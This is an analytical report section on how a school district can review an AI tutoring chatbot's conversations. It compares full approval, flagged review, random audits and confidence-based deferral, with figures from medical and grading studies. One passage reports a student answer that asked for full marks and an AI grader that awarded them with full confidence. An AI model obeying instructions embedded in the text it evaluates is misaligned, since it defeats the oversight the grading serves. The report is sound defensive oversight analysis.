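Vendors change the models behind their chatbots, sometimes several times a year, and checking a sample is a good way to find out whether a change made common faults worse. Suppose 7% of conversations contain an error before an update and 14% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a school needs to read about 300 conversations from each period. Reading both sets takes about 15 hours at the pace in the staffing estimates.

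Reviewers don't have to be perfect for this comparison. If they catch 44% of faults in both periods, about 725 conversations from each are enough. But they have to be equally strict with both sets, so the school should mix old and new conversations and hide the dates. If an AI judge reads the conversations, the school should also keep the judge's model the same for both periods. Otherwise it can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the chatbot or the judge.

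Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a violation rate, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. A school would need a similar or larger sample to detect changes in rare faults. If an update doubled the rate of a grave fault from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 2 in 10,000, reviewers who missed nothing would have to read about 235,000 conversations from before the update and as many from after it to have the same 80% chance of noticing. Each sample would be more than all the conversations students in the example district have in four school days.

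## Which combinations of review hold up

A school can't rely only on an audit that needs several hundred thousand conversations to detect a change in how often a serious fault occurs. Having staff approve every reply would catch more, but few districts have enough people to do it. Districts therefore need the combination of the four forms of review that catches the most faults in the staff hours available.

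### One day in the example district

Suppose that on one day, students in the 50,000-student district have 50,000 conversations with the chatbot, and 10 contain a serious fault, such as a missed sign of danger or a badly wrong explanation. A screener flags 2% of conversations and catches 80% of the serious faults. Reviewers catch 70% of the faults in the conversations they read, and reading a conversation after it has taken place takes them three minutes. These figures are all assumptions. Reviewers who approve messages before they are sent get through 41.2 conversations an hour, which is the estimate from the Eedi simulation.

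| Scheme | Reading time | Serious faults caught | When | Hours per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every reply | 1,214 hours | 7 | Before the student sees them | 173 |
| Read flagged conversations | 50 hours | 5.6 | Afterwards | 9 |
| Hold flagged replies for approval | 50 hours | Up to 5.6 | Before the student sees them | 9 |
| Read a random 500 conversations | 25 hours | 0.07 | Afterwards | 357 |

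Approving everything catches 1.4 more faults than reading the flagged conversations, but takes another 1,164 hours. At the British tutoring rate, catching each extra fault costs about £29,300. The table understates the time approval takes, because the simulated tutors spent only 87 seconds on a conversation. At three minutes per conversation, approving everything would take 2,500 hours.

The random sample finds few serious faults by comparison, but it is cheap and covers conversations that the screener never flags. It includes a serious fault once every ten days, and reviewers notice one about every two weeks of daily use. A district that read both the flagged conversations and the sample would need 75 hours of reading a day, or about 13 people reading for six hours each. Over a 190-day school year, this would cost about £10 per student, compared with £164 for approving everything.

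### What would change the ranking

Flagged review is useful mostly if the screener can detect the faults that matter. Most of the monitoring products described earlier scan students' writing for signs of danger, so they would flag a wrong explanation from the chatbot only by chance. The next table shows how the number of faults caught per day changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Approve everything | Read flagged | Read a random 500 |
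|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5.6 | 0.07 |
| Half the faults are wrong explanations, which the screener flags only by chance | 7 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| All the faults are wrong explanations | 7 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Reviewers catch a third of faults, not 70%, unless a screener has selected the conversations | 3.3 | 5.6 | 0.03 |

In the third row, reading the flagged conversations is exactly as good as reading the same number at random. Approval then catches the most faults and takes the fewest hours per fault, although it takes the fewest hours only because its assumed pace is faster.

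A district can find out fairly quickly which row of the table it is in by running 100 invented conversations with known faults through the screener. This test would take almost no reading and would measure a hit rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. The daily sample would also reveal a weak screener eventually. Over a school year, reading 500 unflagged conversations a day should turn up about three serious faults if the screener works as assumed, and about 13 if it flags only by chance.

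The last row reverses the ranking in the other direction. A reviewer who must approve everything meets a serious fault in one of every 5,000 conversations, while one who reads only flagged conversations meets one in every 125. The laboratory evidence suggests that the first reviewer will miss a larger share of the faults she sees. If she catches fewer than 56% of them, reading only the flagged conversations catches more faults in a twenty-fourth of the time.

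Flagged review usually comes too late to stop the reply. Even if finding a fault afterwards did only a tenth as much good as stopping it, the 50 hours of flagged reading would still do more good per hour than approval. But finding a fault afterwards may sometimes do no good at all, for example when a student has already acted on dangerous advice.

For common faults, the sample is the most efficient form of review. Suppose the chatbot gives away the full solution too early in 10% of conversations. A random 500 would include about 50 of these, and reviewers who caught 70% would mark 35. If the district knew that reviewers caught 70%, it could estimate the true rate from one day's reading as 10%, give or take about three points. Approval would correct about 3,500 of these conversations every day, but the vendor might be able to correct most of them by changing one instruction.

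### Holding flagged replies

A district can also have the software hold a flagged reply until a person approves it. The reviewer reads the same number of conversations but can stop a faulty reply before the student sees it, and 98% of students never have to wait.

The other 2% wait a long time. If 1,000 held replies arrive evenly over six school hours and each takes three minutes to review, they keep an average of 8.3 reviewers busy. With ten reviewers on duty, the Erlang C formula used earlier gives an average queue time of about 53 seconds, so the student waits nearly four minutes in total. Twelve reviewers would cut the queue time to about 9 seconds, but they could shorten the three-minute review only by reading less carefully. Of the 1,000 held replies, 992 are sound.

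Students would wait about 65 hours a day in total for held replies, compared with at least 1,214 hours under full approval, because reviewers would need that long to read every reply.

Holding replies works only if the screener is fast and rarely flags sound drafts. If it flagged 2% of drafts instead of 2% of conversations, and each conversation had eight drafts, it would hold 8,000 replies a day, which would take reviewers 400 hours to read. Reviewers would also catch somewhat fewer than 5.6 faults, because some faults become clear only later in the conversation.

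Holding a reply for review is also the wrong response to a student in distress. A girl who writes that no one will help her should not have to look at an empty screen for four minutes. The software should immediately show a message the school has approved in advance, with a way to reach a person, while a trained adult reads the conversation. For a doubtful chemistry explanation, the chatbot can tell the student that a teacher is checking the answer.

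### Sending a person the cases the software is least sure of

A screener looks for signs of trouble. Under selective deferral, the system instead estimates how likely each of its own answers is to be right, keeps the ones it is most confident about, and sends the rest to a person. Its overall reliability is

R = k × a + (1 − k) × b

where k is the share it keeps, a is the share of those that are right, and b is the share that are right after a person has dealt with them. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly and keeps 70% of them. If its confidence is informative, it might be right on 90% of the ones it keeps, and if people also get 90% right, R is 90%. If its confidence is worthless, it is right on only 80% of what it keeps, and R is 83% for the same amount of human work.

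Medical records provide some of the best evidence on how much review is needed. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. They used clinicians' existing decisions for 136 patients to simulate different ways of choosing which patients to review. They aimed to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected mistake.

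| How the system chose patients for review | Share reviewed to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| By how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the mistakes | 29.8% |

The third method starts from an estimate π of how often a given kind of decision is wrong, then updates it as clinicians check more of them. If they have checked n similar decisions and overturned e, the estimated chance of error is

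(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

If clinicians reverse 6 of 16 checked decisions of one kind, the estimated error rate for that kind rises from 10% to 32%, and patients with such decisions move up the queue. This works because mistakes cluster. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the model's errors. A chatbot's errors may cluster too, for example in certain chemistry topics. But the simulation assumed that clinicians are always right. The perfect-knowledge figure also suggests that roughly a third of the patients began with a mistake, so the simulated system was much less reliable than a good tutoring chatbot.

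*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about hospital patients, such as whether one had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, Sonnet needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, mainly because Sonnet's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. A school comparing chatbots by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

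To meet a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. This mostly follows from the study's assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, and they added a five-point safety margin to each target, so a target of 85% required an estimated 90%, which only near-total review could provide. At the lower target, only three of the 16 systems would still qualify with the same thresholds if reviewers got 70% of referred cases right instead of 90%.

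The evidence from schools comes from marking, where each answer can be compared with a teacher's grade. *CHiLLER* (2026) describes a grader that sent 29 of 180 short answers to teachers. Those 29 included 9 of the 12 answers it had misgraded by two or more marks. With only 12 such errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), the software could mark between 35% and 65% of answers at expert level, depending on the dataset, and left the rest to people.

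If selective deferral worked as well on the district's conversations as it did in *CHiLLER*, it would send reviewers about 8,060 of them a day, containing 7.5 of the 10 serious faults. Reviewers would catch 5.3 of these faults in about 403 hours. The flagged scheme catches roughly as many with an eighth of the reading, so deferral isn't a good substitute for a screener that works. It could be a good addition to a screener that detects danger but not wrong explanations.

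The main weakness of sending only low-confidence grades to teachers is that AI graders can be confident when they are wrong. In one test described in *CHiLLER*, a student's answer asked for full marks, and a grader that hadn't been adapted enough to the task awarded them with maximum confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that AI graders' confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale, and that larger models improve accuracy more than they improve the match between confidence and accuracy. A district therefore has to set the confidence threshold for review using answers that teachers have already marked, as *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) reports earlier researchers doing, rather than picking a figure such as 80% in advance. It also has to reset the threshold for each subject and each new model.

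Uncertainty is also a poor way to decide which outputs to read first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by how likely they are to be wrong, how much harm they would do, whether a person can still do anything about it, and how long the check takes. When people could review 20% of the outputs in its benchmark, this ranking did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Its advantage on another measure depended on assumptions about which errors people can act on. The principle still makes sense for schools, which should review a possible suicide plan before a more probable mistake in last week's homework.

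### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of a combined scheme comes from breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software first scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the software group, one radiologist read the scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

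*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard screening. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports 44.3% fewer readings with the software in interim results on 80,000 women, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.2% fewer in the full trial. Nobody measured the hours saved, which could be a smaller percentage if radiologists spent longer on each scan.

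The rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate how much harm the scheme prevented. Screening found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. In the following two years, doctors diagnosed cancers that screening had missed, 82 in the software group and 93 in the other, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers found with the software were therefore not matched by extra missed cancers in the other group, at least within two years, and some may have been slow-growing. The results are still good evidence that halving the reading for most scans did not make screening worse.

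The software was very good at giving high scores to scans that showed cancer. In the interim results, the 1.2% of scans with the highest scores contained 56% of all the cancers that screening detected in that group. Radiologists also read 30,464 scans with low scores, from 1 to 7, and found six cancers. That is about one in 5,000, which is also the prevalence of serious faults in the example district.

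If the hospital had left those low-scoring scans unread, it would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed six of the 244 detected cancers. Instead, it had at least one person read every woman's scan, whereas flagged review in the district leaves 98% of conversations unread. The trial therefore supports using software to decide which cases need a second reader, but gives much weaker support for using it to decide which cases need no human review.

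Besides sorting the scans, the software showed radiologists its score, and for the higher scores they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the scan without them. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the scores so that readers would be quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and slower in low-risk ones, the shift in criterion described earlier. Readers were told to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them in the full trial. The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the scores and marks, and Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely on the software too much over time.

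Programmes elsewhere report similar results without random assignment. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans after the programme introduced AI, and the reading workload fell by about a third.

A school would be working under much worse conditions than the Swedish trial. The trial's software looked for one disease in standard images from one make of machine, and its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Most of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year. The hospital could calculate its hit rate because biopsies confirmed the cancers the radiologists found and the cancer registry revealed many of those they missed, but a school has no similar record of which students believed a wrong explanation. Cancers were also about 40 times as common among the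 women as serious faults are in the district's conversations. Students learn to avoid the software, and a vendor may replace a chatbot's model in the middle of a term, whereas the trial used one version of its software throughout.

### Where extra safeguards earn their cost

Of the three safeguards in this part, planted errors give the most benefit for the reviewer time they take. In the district's flagged queue, planting 50 faulty conversations a day would take reviewers another 2.5 hours. The time spent per real fault caught would stay the same if the plants raised the hit rate from 70% to 73.5%. In the letter-search experiment described earlier, the hit rate rose by about eight points for the kind of target planted most often. After two days, the district could also use the 100 plants to estimate the reviewers' hit rate to within nine points. It can't do this with real faults because nobody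 knows how many the reviewers missed.

That calculation leaves out the work of writing convincing planted conversations, so districts should share them. Districts also need to plant each kind of fault that matters, because practice at spotting one kind may not help reviewers spot another. Planting is essential in a random audit, where an incorrect hit rate makes the estimate wrong. It is less worthwhile under full approval, where planting 5% would add 2,500 conversations and about 61 hours of reading every day.

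Rotating reviewers to another task is worthwhile when that task is useful. Ten idle minutes after every half hour of flagged reading would raise the paid time from 50 hours to about 67. To keep the cost per fault found the same, the breaks would have to raise the hit rate from 70% to about 93%, which is unlikely for people who already control their own pace. If reviewers spend those ten minutes phoning a counsellor or answering a student's question, the district loses very little.

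A second reading is worth the time only where faults are concentrated. If a second reviewer rereads all 1,000 flagged conversations without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and the two reviewers miss faults independently, she catches 1.7 of the 2.4 faults that the first missed, at about 30 hours per extra fault. If the 100 highest-scoring flags contain half of the faults the screener caught, rereading only those takes five hours and catches 0.84 extra faults, or about six hours per fault. Under full approval, a second reading would take about 580 hours per extra fault.

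In medicine, adding a second reader also helps only modestly. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,270 extra readings. Software can sometimes serve as the extra reader instead. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which scans with a high software score went to a joint meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had picked them out, and this worked better than double reading alone. A school could similarly send a flag to a second person whenever a reviewer dismisses one of the screener's highest scores.

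### What suits each setting

Having a person approve chatbot drafts before they are sent makes most sense in small-group tutoring, where a tutor with three or four students already knows the exercise. She is already paid to be there, and her changes to pacing and tone can help even when a draft has no serious fault, a benefit that the district comparison leaves out. The National Student Support Accelerator judges that current research supports using AI to make tutors more effective, not to replace intensive human tutoring. The tutor's approvals still need checking. If a colleague reread a few dozen approved drafts each month, the program could begin to estimate how often tutors miss faults, which the first Eedi trial didn't measure. A teacher with a class of 30 can't approve every draft before it is sent, and should treat the chatbot as a general assistant.

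A course forum can hold answers for review because students already expect to wait. In Lausanne, reading every answer before publication would take an instructor about 45 minutes on an ordinary day and nearly three hours a day before exams. The method Oni and colleagues tested would suit a forum well, because questions recur and the instructor's decisions accumulate. The kinds of answer the instructor has repeatedly endorsed could go out at once, clearly labelled, while the rest wait for review. If half the answers skipped review, the daily load before exams would fall to about an hour and a half. Nobody appears to have tried this on a course forum yet, and because 45% of answers in Lausanne were deleted, an instructor should start by releasing very few without review.

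For a general assistant on school accounts, the best choice is to review flagged conversations for danger and a random sample for teaching quality, with planted errors in both. If software can recalculate an answer, it should do so before the student sees the reply. The district should also be willing to block some subjects. Suppose chemistry accounts for 5% of conversations and 3 of the 10 serious faults each day. Blocking it would prevent those three faults without any review, but students would lose help in 2,500 conversations a day, and some would take their questions to an unreviewed app.

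Outside school hours, reviewers can leave a wrong explanation until morning, but they need to respond immediately to a sign that a student is in danger. If 41% of the district's flags arrive outside school hours, as conversations did in the university figures cited earlier, reviewers would have about 410 to read. That would keep slightly more than one person busy over 18 hours, so the district would need at least two on duty. A school of 1,000 students would have about eight flags in the same period, too few to justify its own night shift, so it would have to share one with other schools. If a school can't arrange for a trained adult to respond at night, it should turn the chatbot off or at least tell students that nobody is reading and show them whom to call.
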